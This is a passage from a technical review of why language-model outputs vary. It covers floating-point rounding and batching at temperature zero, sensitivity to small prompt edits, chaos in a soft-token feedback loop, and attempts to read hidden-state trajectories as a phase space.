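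## How much does a tiny change in the input or the arithmetic alter the text?

A model often gives different texts for the same prompt even at temperature zero, where there is no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test of Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion parameters. The model responded 1,000 times at temperature zero to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. The next words were "Queens, New York" in 992 of them and "New York City" in the other 8.

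Two runs can differ because the computer rounds its sums differently, because someone edits the prompt, or because the sampler uses a different seed, the number from which software generates its random numbers. Rounding changes the logits slightly at every step. An edit changes the starting state once. A new seed changes the random draws but not the probabilities.

### Rounding and near-ties

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234 and rounds this to 1,230, and the same happens if it adds another 4. If it first adds the two 4s and then adds 1,230, it gets 1,238 and rounds this to 1,240.

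Models usually run in BF16, a number format that keeps 7 binary digits after the leading 1. FP16 keeps 10 and FP32 keeps 23, but FP32 takes twice as much memory as the other two. In BF16, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so logits in this range can only be multiples of 0.125.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how this affects a close decision. Two BF16 runs on the same question diverged at a point where the first gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The first pair corresponds to a logit gap of 0.125, one step on the grid, and the second to a tie. Greedy decoding therefore chose "know" in the first run and "have" in the second, and each run continued from its own text.

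Researchers disagree about why the order of additions varies. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to parallel threads on the graphics processor (GPU) that run in a varying order. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this because multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives results that are identical down to the last bit. The lab attributes the variation to servers processing several users' requests together in a batch, with the software choosing an order of additions to suit the batch size. That size depends on how many other people are using the server, so users cannot control it. When the lab substituted operations that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the best version of this fix took 42 seconds instead of 26.

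### How often do greedy texts part?

Yuan and colleagues ran models under 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, on the MATH500 mathematics problems. The greedy texts diverged on over 90% of the problems with BF16 arithmetic and on 2.2% with FP32. A problem counts as divergent if any of the 12 texts differs from the others, so the rate for a single pair of setups would be lower.

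The effects were largest for long texts. On the 2024 AIME contest, the model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the setups, which is fewer than three of the contest's 30 problems. The length of its answers had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, compared with about 200 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write long chains of reasoning.

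In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran passages through Qwen2.5-0.5B individually, repeated those runs as a control, and then ran each passage in a batch of 32. The control runs never changed the most likely next token. In FP16, batching changed it at 62 of 32,640 steps. At all 62, the gap between the top two logits was below 0.05, while only 4.3% of all steps had a gap that small.

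They also compared the formats on one GPU, where batching caused 320 flips in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. If flips occurred independently at these rates during generation, changing the batch size would alter about 99% of BF16 texts and half of FP16 texts within 500 tokens. The typical disturbance was about eight times as large in BF16 as in FP16, as expected, since BF16 has three fewer binary digits of precision.

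The disturbance is systematic, however. About half of the steps in BF16 and FP16 had none, and batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same statistics. With passages of 512 tokens, no batch size made a difference. With 384 tokens, a batch of 32 changed nothing, while batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap at more than half of the steps. Someone who tested only one length could wrongly conclude that the model is deterministic. This may also be why studies disagree about batch size. Yuan and colleagues found more variation with small batches, while Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found more with large ones.

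Changing only the number format can also change the text. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared BF16 with FP16 on the same hardware and found different texts for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and the test. For TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, 59 of 100 pairs of answers to grade-school mathematics problems diverged. The median logit gap between the two leading tokens at the point of divergence was about 0.00001, and in 30 of the 59 cases the two tokens were exactly tied in BF16. In the pairs that did not diverge, the median gap at comparable steps was 5.9. The error accumulated over the model's 22 layers did not distinguish the two groups.

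Two interventions that target small gaps support this explanation. Du and colleagues recomputed the final logits in FP32 whenever the gap fell below 0.001, which happened at about 1% of steps. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of identical texts by 22 to 36 percentage points, but the benefit disappeared at batch sizes of 8 or more, where errors from earlier layers dominated. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained a model to have wider gaps, which reduced the share of texts that differed between batch sizes from 53.8% to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. Lowering the temperature further would not help, because dividing the logits by a small number enlarges the gap and the error by the same factor.

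### When two runs share their random numbers

Above temperature zero, rounding changes the probabilities from which the sampler draws. Fu and colleagues measured these changes in four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of GPU. They ran each test question 50 times, varying the other inputs in the batch, and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%.

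Nearly all of the larger changes affected tokens with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the softmax turns a small shift δ in a token's logit into a change of about p(1 − p)δ in its probability p. A shift of 0.125 changes a probability of 0.5 by about 0.03 and a probability of 0.99 by about 0.001.

Small changes in the next-token probabilities add up over a long text. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is also the smallest possible chance that a draw from one differs from a draw from the other, which is reached when the two draws share random numbers in the best possible way. If this distance is 0.001 at every step and the draws share random numbers in this way, the chance that two runs are still identical after 500 tokens is 0.999^500, or about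 61%. After 5,000 tokens, it is less than 1%.

Ordinary sampling can exceed this minimum. Suppose a sampler chooses among ten tokens, each with probability 0.1, by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and finding which token's interval contains it. In a second run, rounding lowers the first token's probability to 0.099 and raises the last one's to 0.101. The total variation distance is 0.001, but all nine boundaries between the intervals move by 0.001, so the same random number picks a different token with probability 0.009. At that rate, 99% of pairs of runs diverge within 500 tokens. The effect of a rounding error on sampled text therefore depends partly on how the software turns random numbers into tokens.

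Texts sampled with different seeds diverge much sooner. If the top token had a probability of 0.9 at every step and many unlikely tokens shared the rest, two independent draws would match about 81% of the time, so only about 12% of pairs of texts would still be identical after ten tokens.

### Small edits to the prompt

An extra space or a reordered phrase is a tiny change to a reader, but it can change the tokens the model receives and therefore all the probabilities that follow. If an edit shifted the next-token distribution by 0.05 in total variation at every step, half of the pairs of texts generated from the original and edited inputs would differ within about 14 tokens, even if both were sampled with the same random numbers.

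Many of the most striking figures come from older studies. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that the accuracy of Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023, differed by 45.48 points between its best and worst prompts. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) cites another 2024 study, by Sclar and colleagues, in which changes to capitalization and spacing produced a wide spread of scores in models of every size. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites 2022 work in which the order of the examples in a prompt caused large swings. These results established that the problem exists, but the gap between the best and worst prompts is an extreme that tends to grow with the number of prompts tried, so it doesn't show the effect of a typical edit.

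Recent measurements show smaller effects. In *Brittlebench* (2026), typos and spacing changes consistently lowered accuracy by several points, even in the largest models tested. The effects of paraphrases are harder to interpret, because a language model that rewrites a question may also make it easier. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) covers seven kinds of edit, including doubled and missing spaces, in 11 models. It uses the same paraphrases for every model, so differences between models could not come from the wording. In two model families, smaller models reacted more to changes in the second half of the prompt, and larger models reacted more to changes in the first half.

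An experimenter who samples also needs to know the stochastic floor, the rate at which two undisturbed runs of the same prompt end differently. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question with probability 0.7. Two runs then disagree 42% of the time. If an edit lowers the probability to 0.6, a run with the edit and a run without it disagree 46% of the time, only 4 percentage points above the floor.

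*Compared to What?* (2026) proposes several controls for such experiments. One is to sample the unchanged prompt repeatedly, at a temperature of 0.7, to measure how much the output varies without any edit. Another is to put a fixed, irrelevant sentence in front of the prompt. The main control is a paraphrase that changes about the same share of tokens as the edit under study. Without it, an experimenter who changes a patient's gender in a medical question might attribute to gender an effect that any edit of that size would have had.

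### Is this chaos?

In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) added tiny amounts to the input vectors of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B and measured how far the final hidden state moved. They describe three regimes. The smallest changes round away, so the output stays the same to the last bit. Somewhat larger changes make the output jump because of rounding errors. With still larger changes, the output follows the change in the input.

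In the FP32 sweeps, most steps had no effect and a few caused jumps. Dividing a jump by the tiny step that caused it gave average slopes from hundreds of thousands to millions. But the hidden state never moved by more than 0.015, and the gap between the top two logits hardly changed. In one direction, averaging over about 100 slightly disturbed runs reduced the measured sensitivity from above 900 to about 600, close to the 615 calculated from the network's derivative. In a constructed near-tie, about 16% of pairs of neighbouring points on a fine grid of disturbances had different winning tokens.

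These experiments concern a single pass through the layers, which is one step of generation. Chaos in the text would require a small difference to grow exponentially from token to token. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's data suggest that rounding differences don't do this, at least in their small model. The disturbance at the latest tokens of a generation was only 1.18 times as large as at the earliest, whereas an exponent of just 0.01 per token would multiply it by 148 over 500 tokens. Yuan and colleagues write that small errors accumulate as a model generates text, but a disturbance of constant size is enough to explain why the texts diverge, because a longer text contains more near-ties between candidate tokens.

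Pairs of texts also diverge differently from chaotic trajectories. With a total variation distance of 0.001 at each token, about 0.1% of pairs have diverged after one token, 1% after ten and 10% after 100. This share grows at first in proportion to the length of the text rather than exponentially. A closer comparison is a marble balanced on the ridge between two wells. The slightest push decides which well it falls into, but its motion isn't chaotic.

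How far apart two texts end up after they first differ depends on how the distance between them is measured. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) records only the position of the first differing token, on the grounds that one flip "permanently forks" the two texts. Under this measure, the two versions of Feynman's birthplace count as a failure, although both are correct. The fork also need not be permanent, because two greedily decoded texts that fall into the same loop can return to identical states once copies of the loop fill the context window.

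Answers can agree where texts don't. Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct write programs in both number formats. Only 26.2% of the pairs of texts were identical, but 97.6% had the same result when run against the tests. On mathematics problems, however, 19% of the same model's answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, therefore distinguish between getting the same bits, the same distribution of outputs and the same meaning. They argue that developers should aim for the last two, because a single reproducible text hides how uncertain the model is. (Despite the title, their subject is randomness, not dynamical chaos.)

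### Could sampled text have a Lyapunov exponent?

For a smooth map, Farid gives the exponent over K steps as

Λ = (1/K) ln σ,

where σ is the largest factor by which the K steps together stretch an infinitesimal disturbance. This definition doesn't carry over to sampled text. With the random numbers held fixed, a tiny change in the logits either leaves the chosen token as it was or replaces it outright, so the derivative is either zero or undefined.

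One alternative starts from two windows that differ in a single token, a distance d(0) apart. Each is continued for K tokens using the same random numbers, and the two end a distance d(K) apart. The average of (1/K) ln(d(K)/d(0)) over many pairs estimates the exponent. If d counts the positions at which two growing texts differ, each new token adds at most one, so texts that start one token apart are at most K + 1 apart after K tokens. The growth rate is then at most ln(K + 1)/K, which is 0.012 for 500 tokens. This bound tends to zero as K grows, so no language model could have a positive exponent in the long run by this measure.

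A distance between meanings, computed by an embedding model, could grow faster, but it has a maximum. If the smallest edit already produces 1% of that maximum, the distance can grow by a factor of 100 at most. With an exponent of 0.1 per token, it would reach the maximum in 46 tokens. An experimenter would have to measure the growth before then, restart from new pairs, and report the embedding model and how the runs shared their random numbers, since both affect the result.

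Next-token probabilities offer a smoother measure. An experimenter could edit one word of a prompt, force both versions to continue with the same text, and track the total variation distance between their next-token distributions. If the distance fell exponentially, the rate would show how fast the edit's effect fades, which is close to what Kirchner wanted the exponent to measure. But forcing the continuation removes the feedback through the model's own token choices, so the rate would describe how the model processes a given text rather than how it generates text.

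Farid notes that nobody has measured the exponent for generation and lists it as an open problem, but a table in the same review marks the divergence of nearby generations as measured. Of the two studies cited there, one examined a model that receives its own continuous output, and the other examined hidden states along chains of reasoning. Neither gives an exponent for sampled text.

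## Can a language model fed its own continuous output be shown to be chaotic?

Sampled text has no useful derivative, but the problem goes away if the program feeds back an average of tokens instead of a single one. Soft Thinking does this while a model reasons. It multiplies each token's embedding (the vector that represents the token at the network's input) by the token's probability and gives the model the sum as its next input. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) studied such a loop in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Jones found strong numerical evidence of chaos and proved that some of the loop's periodic orbits exist, but did not prove that the loop is chaotic.

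### A model that reads an average

Most of the detailed work concerns Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and embeddings of 896 numbers. The model reads a fixed prompt of 37 tokens, in which a system message says that it is talking with another AI and the user says "Hello!". One more vector, x, follows the prompt. From the model's next-token probabilities p(y | x), the program computes

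F(x) = Σ p(y | x) e(y),

where e(y) is the embedding of token y and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. F(x) then takes the place of x after the same prompt, and the step repeats. Jones calls F the soft-token map. Its input never grows, so x is the whole state.

Jones varied two settings, the temperature and the strength of a steering vector added to the hidden states at layer 12. The main vector is the average hidden state of eight philosophical sentences minus that of eight neutral ones. At a strength of 0.07, the added vector is 7% as long as a typical hidden state.

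The map is smooth because every operation in the network and the softmax is smooth. Mixture-of-experts models are an exception, because they send each input to only some of their parts and the output can jump where the choice of parts changes. The map is also bounded because an average of embeddings always lies in the region that the embeddings enclose. By Brouwer's theorem, a continuous map from such a region to itself has at least one fixed point. By Oseledets's theorem, Lyapunov exponents exist at almost every point under any distribution that the map leaves unchanged.

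### What makes small differences grow

The derivative of F shows how much one step stretches a tiny difference between two states. For a model that uses the same vectors to read tokens and to score them, as this one does, Jones writes it as

DF(x) = (1/T) × Σp × J(x).

J(x) is the derivative of the network's final hidden state with respect to x. Σp is the covariance of the token embeddings under the model's next-token distribution, and it is large when probability is spread over tokens with very different embeddings. The factor 1/T comes from dividing the logits by the temperature T.

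Suppose only two tokens have non-negligible probabilities, p and 1 − p. The covariance is then proportional to p(1 − p). At a temperature of 0.1, a tie gives p(1 − p)/T = 2.5, while a logit gap of 1 gives about 0.0005. A slight change in the logits near a tie therefore moves the average a lot.

Chaos is impossible at very high temperatures, where 1/T is so small that every start leads to the same fixed point. Jones proves this, but the proof assumes the worst case at every step and applies only above a threshold temperature of at least 2,700. In four long unsteered runs across the temperature range, chaos appeared only between about 0.6 and 1.9. At very low temperatures, the loop approaches greedy decoding with a memory of one token, and chaos can persist only where the most likely tokens are nearly tied.

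The network also matters, because if the final hidden state were simply x, each step would lower an energy and the loop could never cycle. Steering acted mainly through the covariance. At the same temperature, the softmax and the averaging stretched differences by 2.58 nats per step more in chaotic runs than in nearly unsteered ones, while the network's contribution was nearly the same.

### Two competing tokens are not enough

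Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, studied a simpler loop with two tokens, A and B. Let u be the share of A minus the share of B. If the network passes on the mixture without distortion, the next value is

u′ = tanh((b + Lu)/2).

Here b is the average preference for A over B, and L measures how strongly that preference depends on the previous token. If b is zero, the balanced mixture is stable when L is below 2 and unstable when L is above 2. With L = 4, a mixture of 51% A and 49% B becomes about 98% A within ten steps. With L = 1, mixtures of 70/30 and 30/70 both end up within a tiny fraction of a percent of 50/50. In continuations by Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it, L was mostly above 2. *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (Wang, 2026) proves that 2 is also the threshold for any finite number of options if a fixed matrix replaces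 the network. Below that threshold, every starting mixture converges to the same fixed point.

With constant b and L, however, Backour's map cannot be chaotic. If L is positive, a larger u always gives a larger u′, so u moves in one direction until it settles. If L is negative, the loop can at most alternate between two values. A map on a line needs to both rise and fall to produce chaos. Jones found that shape in some chaotic runs of the full model, in which the state visits six thin bands in turn. Plotting its position in a band against its position on the previous visit often gives a single hump.

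Real networks do not preserve mixtures faithfully either. Backour replaced a word in a question about colour with a blend of half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky", or similar words. The models answered "red" with a probability of 99.5%, not 50%. Training made this worse. On a scale where 1 means the mixture is perfectly preserved, Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.13 and untrained networks of the same design scored 0.61. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) reports a similar effect in Soft Thinking, where the reasoning mostly follows the most likely token at each step.

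### Where the loop is chaotic

To measure the Lyapunov exponent, Jones started a second copy of the loop one millionth away from the first, recorded the distance between them after each step, and then reset it. A run counted as chaotic if the exponent was above 0.001 per step over 300 steps and no cycle of up to 32 steps appeared.

Of the 262,144 combinations of temperature and steering strength on a grid, 30% passed this test. Jones ran a random sample of 192 of these for 100,000 steps, and 143 (74%) never settled into a cycle. The other 49 were long chaotic transients, which resemble metastable sets. Exponents computed from the network's exact derivative agreed with those from the paired copies to within 0.0041.

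The 30% figure is for a small region that Jones chose after looking at earlier scans. Over a much wider range of settings, 7% of the grid was chaotic. With other prompts the share ranged from 5.9% to 14.9%, and even a single random vector as the prompt gave 8 to 10%. Random steering directions produced slightly more chaos than the philosophical one, so the chaos does not depend on the meaning of the direction. The prompt mainly determined which settings were chaotic. Almost half of the grid was chaotic under at least one of 19 prompts, but only 3% was chaotic under at least half of them.

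Larger models behaved similarly. Temperature alone produced chaos in 11 of 14 models that did not use a mixture of experts. With steering, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was chaotic in 20.8% of a grid of combinations, while Qwen2.5-72B was chaotic only in a narrow band, with six confirmed cases among 1,024 combinations.

Taking the most likely token at each step turns the loop's output into text. At some settings the text repeats "is it", and at others it repeats "The existence" paragraph after paragraph. In a chaotic run, the text can switch irregularly between "The question" and "The existence". But a run can be chaotic even when its text repeats. In one set of 182 chaotic runs, 65 had text that repeated exactly for 2,000 steps. In the clearest case, the same seven tokens kept recurring while the probability of one of them varied irregularly between 0.235 and 0.254.

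### Doublings and slow passages

Simple maps often become chaotic through period doubling, and so did this loop. As the steering strength increased, its cycle lengthened from three steps to six, then twelve, and so on. In a broad class of maps with a single smooth hump, the distances between successive doublings shrink by a factor that approaches Feigenbaum's constant, about 4.6692. Jones located nine doublings, the last at a cycle of 768 steps. The ratios between successive distances were 14.93, 3.12, 4.50, 4.62, 4.66, 4.667 and 4.6688. This agreement supports the diagnosis of chaos, but it isn't evidence of anything specific to language, because Feigenbaum's constant appears in many unrelated systems.

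Cycles can also vanish in a fold, where a stable cycle meets an unstable one and both disappear. Just past the fold, trajectories still slow down near the place where the cycle was. Let u be the position along the critical direction and ε the distance past the fold. One trip around the former cycle changes u approximately to

u′ = u + aε + bu².

Jones calculated a and b from the network's derivatives, without fitting them to any trajectories. For the "is it" cycle, the formula predicted a passage of 144 trips when ε was 0.000003 and 14 trips when it was 0.0001, and the network's passages took the same numbers of trips.

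Jones then wrote down forecasts for four other folds before running the trajectories. A version of the formula that treats the trips as a continuous flow came within one trip in 42 of 48 cases. The standard set in advance required every forecast to be within one trip, so the tests did not fully meet it. In the first stage, the main forecast used a different version, which missed once in 24 cases. Jones made the continuous version the main forecast for the second stage, where it missed six times in 24, all at the same fold. Passages there were 3% to 5% shorter than predicted.

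### What the proofs cover

Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a range certain to contain the true value. Jones used it to prove that the soft-token map of the 0.5B model has a cycle of exactly eight steps that attracts nearby states. The proof covers all 24 layers and the full vocabulary, and uses the weights exactly as stored.

A second proof shows that a two-step cycle and a three-step cycle both exist at the same temperature and steering strength, and that both attract nearby states. One produces "is it" and the other "The existence". The text the loop settles into therefore depends on where it starts. However, the regions proved to lead to each cycle are extremely small, and Jones did not prove which cycle the usual starting state reaches.

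These proofs do not establish chaos. On a line, a continuous map with a cycle of three must also have cycles of every other length, but this isn't true in higher dimensions. For example, rotating a disc by a third of a turn gives cycles of three without chaos. The evidence for chaos therefore comes only from finite runs, and a run that stays irregular for 100,000 steps could still settle later.

### Rounding errors that grow

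The way a server groups requests affects how its sums are rounded. In ordinary generation, this matters mainly when two tokens are nearly tied. In a chaotic loop, the rounding difference should grow exponentially. With an exponent of 0.3 per step, a difference of one part in 10^16 would reach 1% after about 107 steps.

Jones tested this in 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 decimal digits. Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic settings of the 0.5B model twice each from the same start, changing only the grouping. The texts differed in 173 of the chaotic cases and only 7 of the periodic ones. The chaotic runs separated at about the time their exponents implied. When the grouping stayed the same, the runs were identical to the last bit. In BF16, nearly all pairs separated within one or two steps, whether chaotic or periodic.

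The effect on answers was less clear. Jones gave the 0.5B model 96 additions of two-digit numbers with a short Soft Thinking procedure. At a temperature of 1, changing the grouping changed 56% of the answers, but the model had solved only 23 of the problems. At a temperature of about 2.5, it solved 90, and no answers changed. On 256 grade-school problems, Soft Thinking with its published settings changed 21% of the answers of a 7-billion-parameter model. Feeding back only the most likely token changed 17.6%, so the averaging may contribute little to these changes.

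### Loops inside the network

Other models feed back hidden states instead of averaged embeddings. A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly before it writes a token, so each step of its loop is a pass through those layers. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* that accuracy often peaks after a certain number of passes and then collapses. Training the model to settle at stable fixed points reduced the drop in accuracy but did not eliminate it.

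*Parcae* (2026) links the failure to the share of the old hidden state that each pass carries over. Training runs diverged when this share was 1 or more. But a smaller share does not guarantee that the state settles. In *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, Kim (2026) kept it at 0.90 in small networks trained to decide whether a number was positive or negative. All fifteen networks in the main comparison had perfect accuracy, but they reached their decisions differently. In some, a stable state vanished in a fold, and Kim predicted the time to a decision from the network's derivatives, as Jones later did for pretrained models. In one, the state began to cycle with a period of about 42 passes and never settled.

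Oscillation does not necessarily mean chaos, because two nearby states can oscillate forever while staying close together. Kim found no period doubling, and Jones found oscillation but no chaos in Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters.

Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, examined two versions of GPT-2 small that reason in hidden states for six steps before answering. They describe one, CODI, as a stable attractor and the other, COCONUT, as an unstable, expanding system. Their main measure is the logarithm of the ratio between the lengths of successive steps, which is not a Lyapunov exponent because it follows one trajectory instead of comparing two. The sum of these logarithms over a run depends only on the lengths of the first and last steps, so their average would be close to zero in a long chaotic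 run that stays within bounds.

### From the soft-token map to ordinary text

Jones limits the claims to a loop with a fixed prompt and a window of one embedding, and does not claim that ordinary sampling is chaotic. Most of the scans use steering, and nearly all of the detailed work on folds, doublings and proofs uses the 0.5B model. In ordinary generation, the context grows and the program feeds back one real token at a time, so it differs from the loop by more than the randomness of sampling, though Farid calls the loop a deterministic version of generation.

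Relaxing these restrictions had mixed effects. Qwen2.5-7B was chaotic at more than four fifths of the temperatures tested when it read its last 8 or 16 averaged embeddings, compared with one third when it read only one. Replacing the exact average with the average of a few sampled tokens shortened the slow passages near a fold. At the smallest distance from the fold tested, they lasted about 8 steps with eight samples, compared with 120 with the exact average.

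Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, measured an exponent for sampled tokens in another artificial loop, a ring of tokens in which a program repeatedly replaces each one with a sample based on its neighbours. Two rings that differ in one token receive the same random numbers, and the exponent is the rate at which the number of differences grows. In Pythia-410M, it changed from negative to positive between training steps 256 and 512, so it partly reflects what the model has learned. But a sharp phase transition in the same experiment came from the design of the ring, where a newline token took over at low temperature. Adding a single start-of-text token largely prevented this.

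Jones also looked for an effect on ordinary answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy at multiplying two-digit numbers was 7.1 percentage points lower on prompts whose soft-token loop was chaotic, but the gap disappeared after Jones accounted for problem difficulty.

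## Do a model's hidden states trace out a phase space as it writes?

The state of Jones's loop is a single vector, so its path shows the whole system. Ordinary generation also produces a vector at every step, the hidden state of the newest token, and several groups of researchers treat the sequence of these vectors as a trajectory. They look in it for attractors, basins, fractal shapes and chaos, which physicists find in a phase space, the space of a system's possible states. The vectors certainly have structure, but that structure reveals the dynamics of text generation only if a point in the space determines what comes next and the same measurement gives a different answer for text without those dynamics.

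### What a point has to determine

The final hidden state of the newest token determines only the probabilities of the next token. At the following step, attention also reads the stored results for all the earlier tokens. Suppose two stories both end with "She opened the letter and read aloud:". Their final hidden states could be almost identical, since an opening quotation mark should follow in both. But the contents of the letter depend on who wrote it, which appears earlier in the text.

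In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) also concluded, from measurements, that the state is spread over the whole context window. The distances they measured between single hidden states were noisy and often poorly related to differences in meaning.

The hidden states of all tokens at all layers do determine the future. For GPT-2 small and a text of 1,000 tokens, that is 12 × 768 × 1,000, or about nine million numbers. But the text determines all of these numbers, so they are a much longer description of the same state. Each possible text gives one point in the space of hidden states, and the points in between correspond to no text. An experimenter can start from a point in between by adding a small vector to the prompt's embeddings, as Jaca and colleagues did, but every token the model then adds to its input is an ordinary one.

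Physicists can often observe only part of a system's state. One photograph of a marble doesn't show its velocity, for example, but two taken in quick succession do. Takens's theorem extends this idea to smooth deterministic systems, where a long enough stack of successive measurements of one quantity usually reconstructs the whole state. For text, the stack may have to be as long as the context window, since the name of the letter's author may have appeared 900 tokens earlier. Jaca and colleagues used stacks of 16 tokens.

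### Across layers and across tokens

Two of the three clocks give a path of hidden states. One path follows a single token up through the layers, and the other follows the newest token's state at a fixed layer as the text grows. In an ordinary model, each layer has its own weights, so the path across layers doesn't come from repeating one rule and has no attractor in the usual sense. The path in a looped model such as Huginn can have one. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) shows that Huginn's state converges for many tokens but circles or drifts steadily for others.

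Jaca and colleagues measured the path across layers in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 28 layers. A disturbance grew in the first layers, stayed level through the middle and shrank at the end. It remained proportional to its initial size, as expected of any smooth function over a short range. These measurements don't show whether differences grow from one generated token to the next.

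*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) separately measures how far each hidden state is from the one at the previous token and from the one at the previous layer. It compares these distances between correct and incorrect answers, and between Qwen3-0.6B, a reasoning model, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model. The models also differ in size and training data, so a difference between them may not be due to reasoning.

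Length is another possible confounder, because harder problems tend to get longer answers. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) uses regression to remove the effect of length from both the hidden states and the difficulty ratings. After this correction, the hidden states of reasoning models still explained 22% to 37% of the variation in difficulty among programming problems, depending on the model.

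### Is there chaos in a chain of thought?

To test for chaos, Jaca and colleagues had a model continue a prompt under greedy decoding, with and without a random vector of length about 0.0004 added to the prompt's embeddings. In about 90% of pairs, the two runs began with the same tokens, and the distance between their final-layer hidden states could shrink. Then one token differed, and the distance jumped to about its maximum within a few steps.

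Exponential curves fitted these distances poorly, and Jaca and colleagues accept that they cannot give a robust Lyapunov exponent. Instead, they report the number of tokens before the first difference. They still interpret the jumps, together with the bounded hidden states, as a signature of chaos. But as with rounding errors, a near-tie between two tokens would be enough to explain the jumps.

Averaging can make such a jump look like gradual growth. If a program averages the hidden states over a sliding window of 16 tokens, a sudden change becomes a ramp 16 tokens long. Jaca and colleagues also compared the texts sentence by sentence with an embedding model and found that the distances grew more smoothly, which they attribute to the averaging within each sentence.

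Jaca and colleagues' most informative experiment limited how many tokens attention could read. The two runs never diverged when each token could read only itself. They diverged almost at once with very small limits, never with intermediate limits, and late with large ones. Their explanation for the intermediate case is that the disturbed prompt dropped out of reach once the runs had written enough identical tokens. One would expect this from the Markov property.

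### Counting returns

A recurrence plot marks every pair of moments when a system's states are within a threshold distance of each other. *Nonlinear Methods for Analyzing Pose in Behavioral Research* (2026), a guide for scientists who study body movement, defines the usual summary measures. The recurrence rate is the share of pairs that are marked. Determinism is the share of marked pairs that lie on diagonal lines of at least two or three marks, and laminarity is the corresponding share for vertical lines. If a text repeats a sentence, the states at tokens 11, 12 and 13 may return close to those at tokens 1, 2 and 3, which gives a diagonal line. If a text repeats the word "very", the states stay in about the same place, which gives vertical lines as well as diagonal ones.

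Farid computed determinism from GPT-2's final hidden states for ten prompts, choosing the threshold so that 5% of pairs were marked. The median was 0.67 at a temperature of 0.3, 0.32 at 0.9 and 0.17 at 1.6. For comparison, independent random points would have a determinism of about 0.10 if a line needs only two marks, because each marked pair has two diagonal neighbours and each neighbour is marked 5% of the time. Determinism therefore distinguishes looping, coherent and incoherent text. The frequency spectrum was less useful because it was nearly flat for both coherent and incoherent text.

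*Is my model "mind blurting"?* (Pham, Jafari and Salim, 2026) proposes recurrence measures for long chains of reasoning, because response length is a poor guide to how effective the reasoning was. The measures could help find runs that keep returning to the same step in different words, which an exact search for repeated text misses.

Jaca and colleagues found mostly isolated marks at the first layer and many short diagonals at the last, which they compare with the Lorenz system, a simplified weather model that is the standard example of chaos. But repeated phrases also produce short diagonals. Pipis and colleagues found that small reasoning models often repeat themselves under greedy decoding, and Jaca and colleagues traced some regular patterns in their plots to lists and templates in the text.

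### How many dimensions?

A set of points has correlation dimension d if the share of pairs closer than a distance ε grows like ε^d when ε is small. For points spread evenly along a line, doubling ε doubles the number of close pairs, so d is 1, and on a surface the number quadruples, so d is 2. Researchers look for a fractional dimension because many chaotic attractors have one.

The estimate needs a lot of data. A text of 10,000 tokens has about 50 million pairs of points. If the dimension were 10, reducing the distance threshold tenfold would divide the number of close pairs by ten billion, leaving none. The data could then show the power law over at most a sixfold range of distances, which is little evidence for a power law.

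Jaca and colleagues found that first-layer states resembled random vectors, apart from exact repeats of the same token, while last-layer states behaved like a low-dimensional system. When they sampled at a temperature of 0.6 instead of decoding greedily, the last-layer pattern broke down. They concluded that randomness suppresses the chaos. But sampling also reduces repetition, and repetition lowers the dimension, so the change in repetition could explain the result without chaos.

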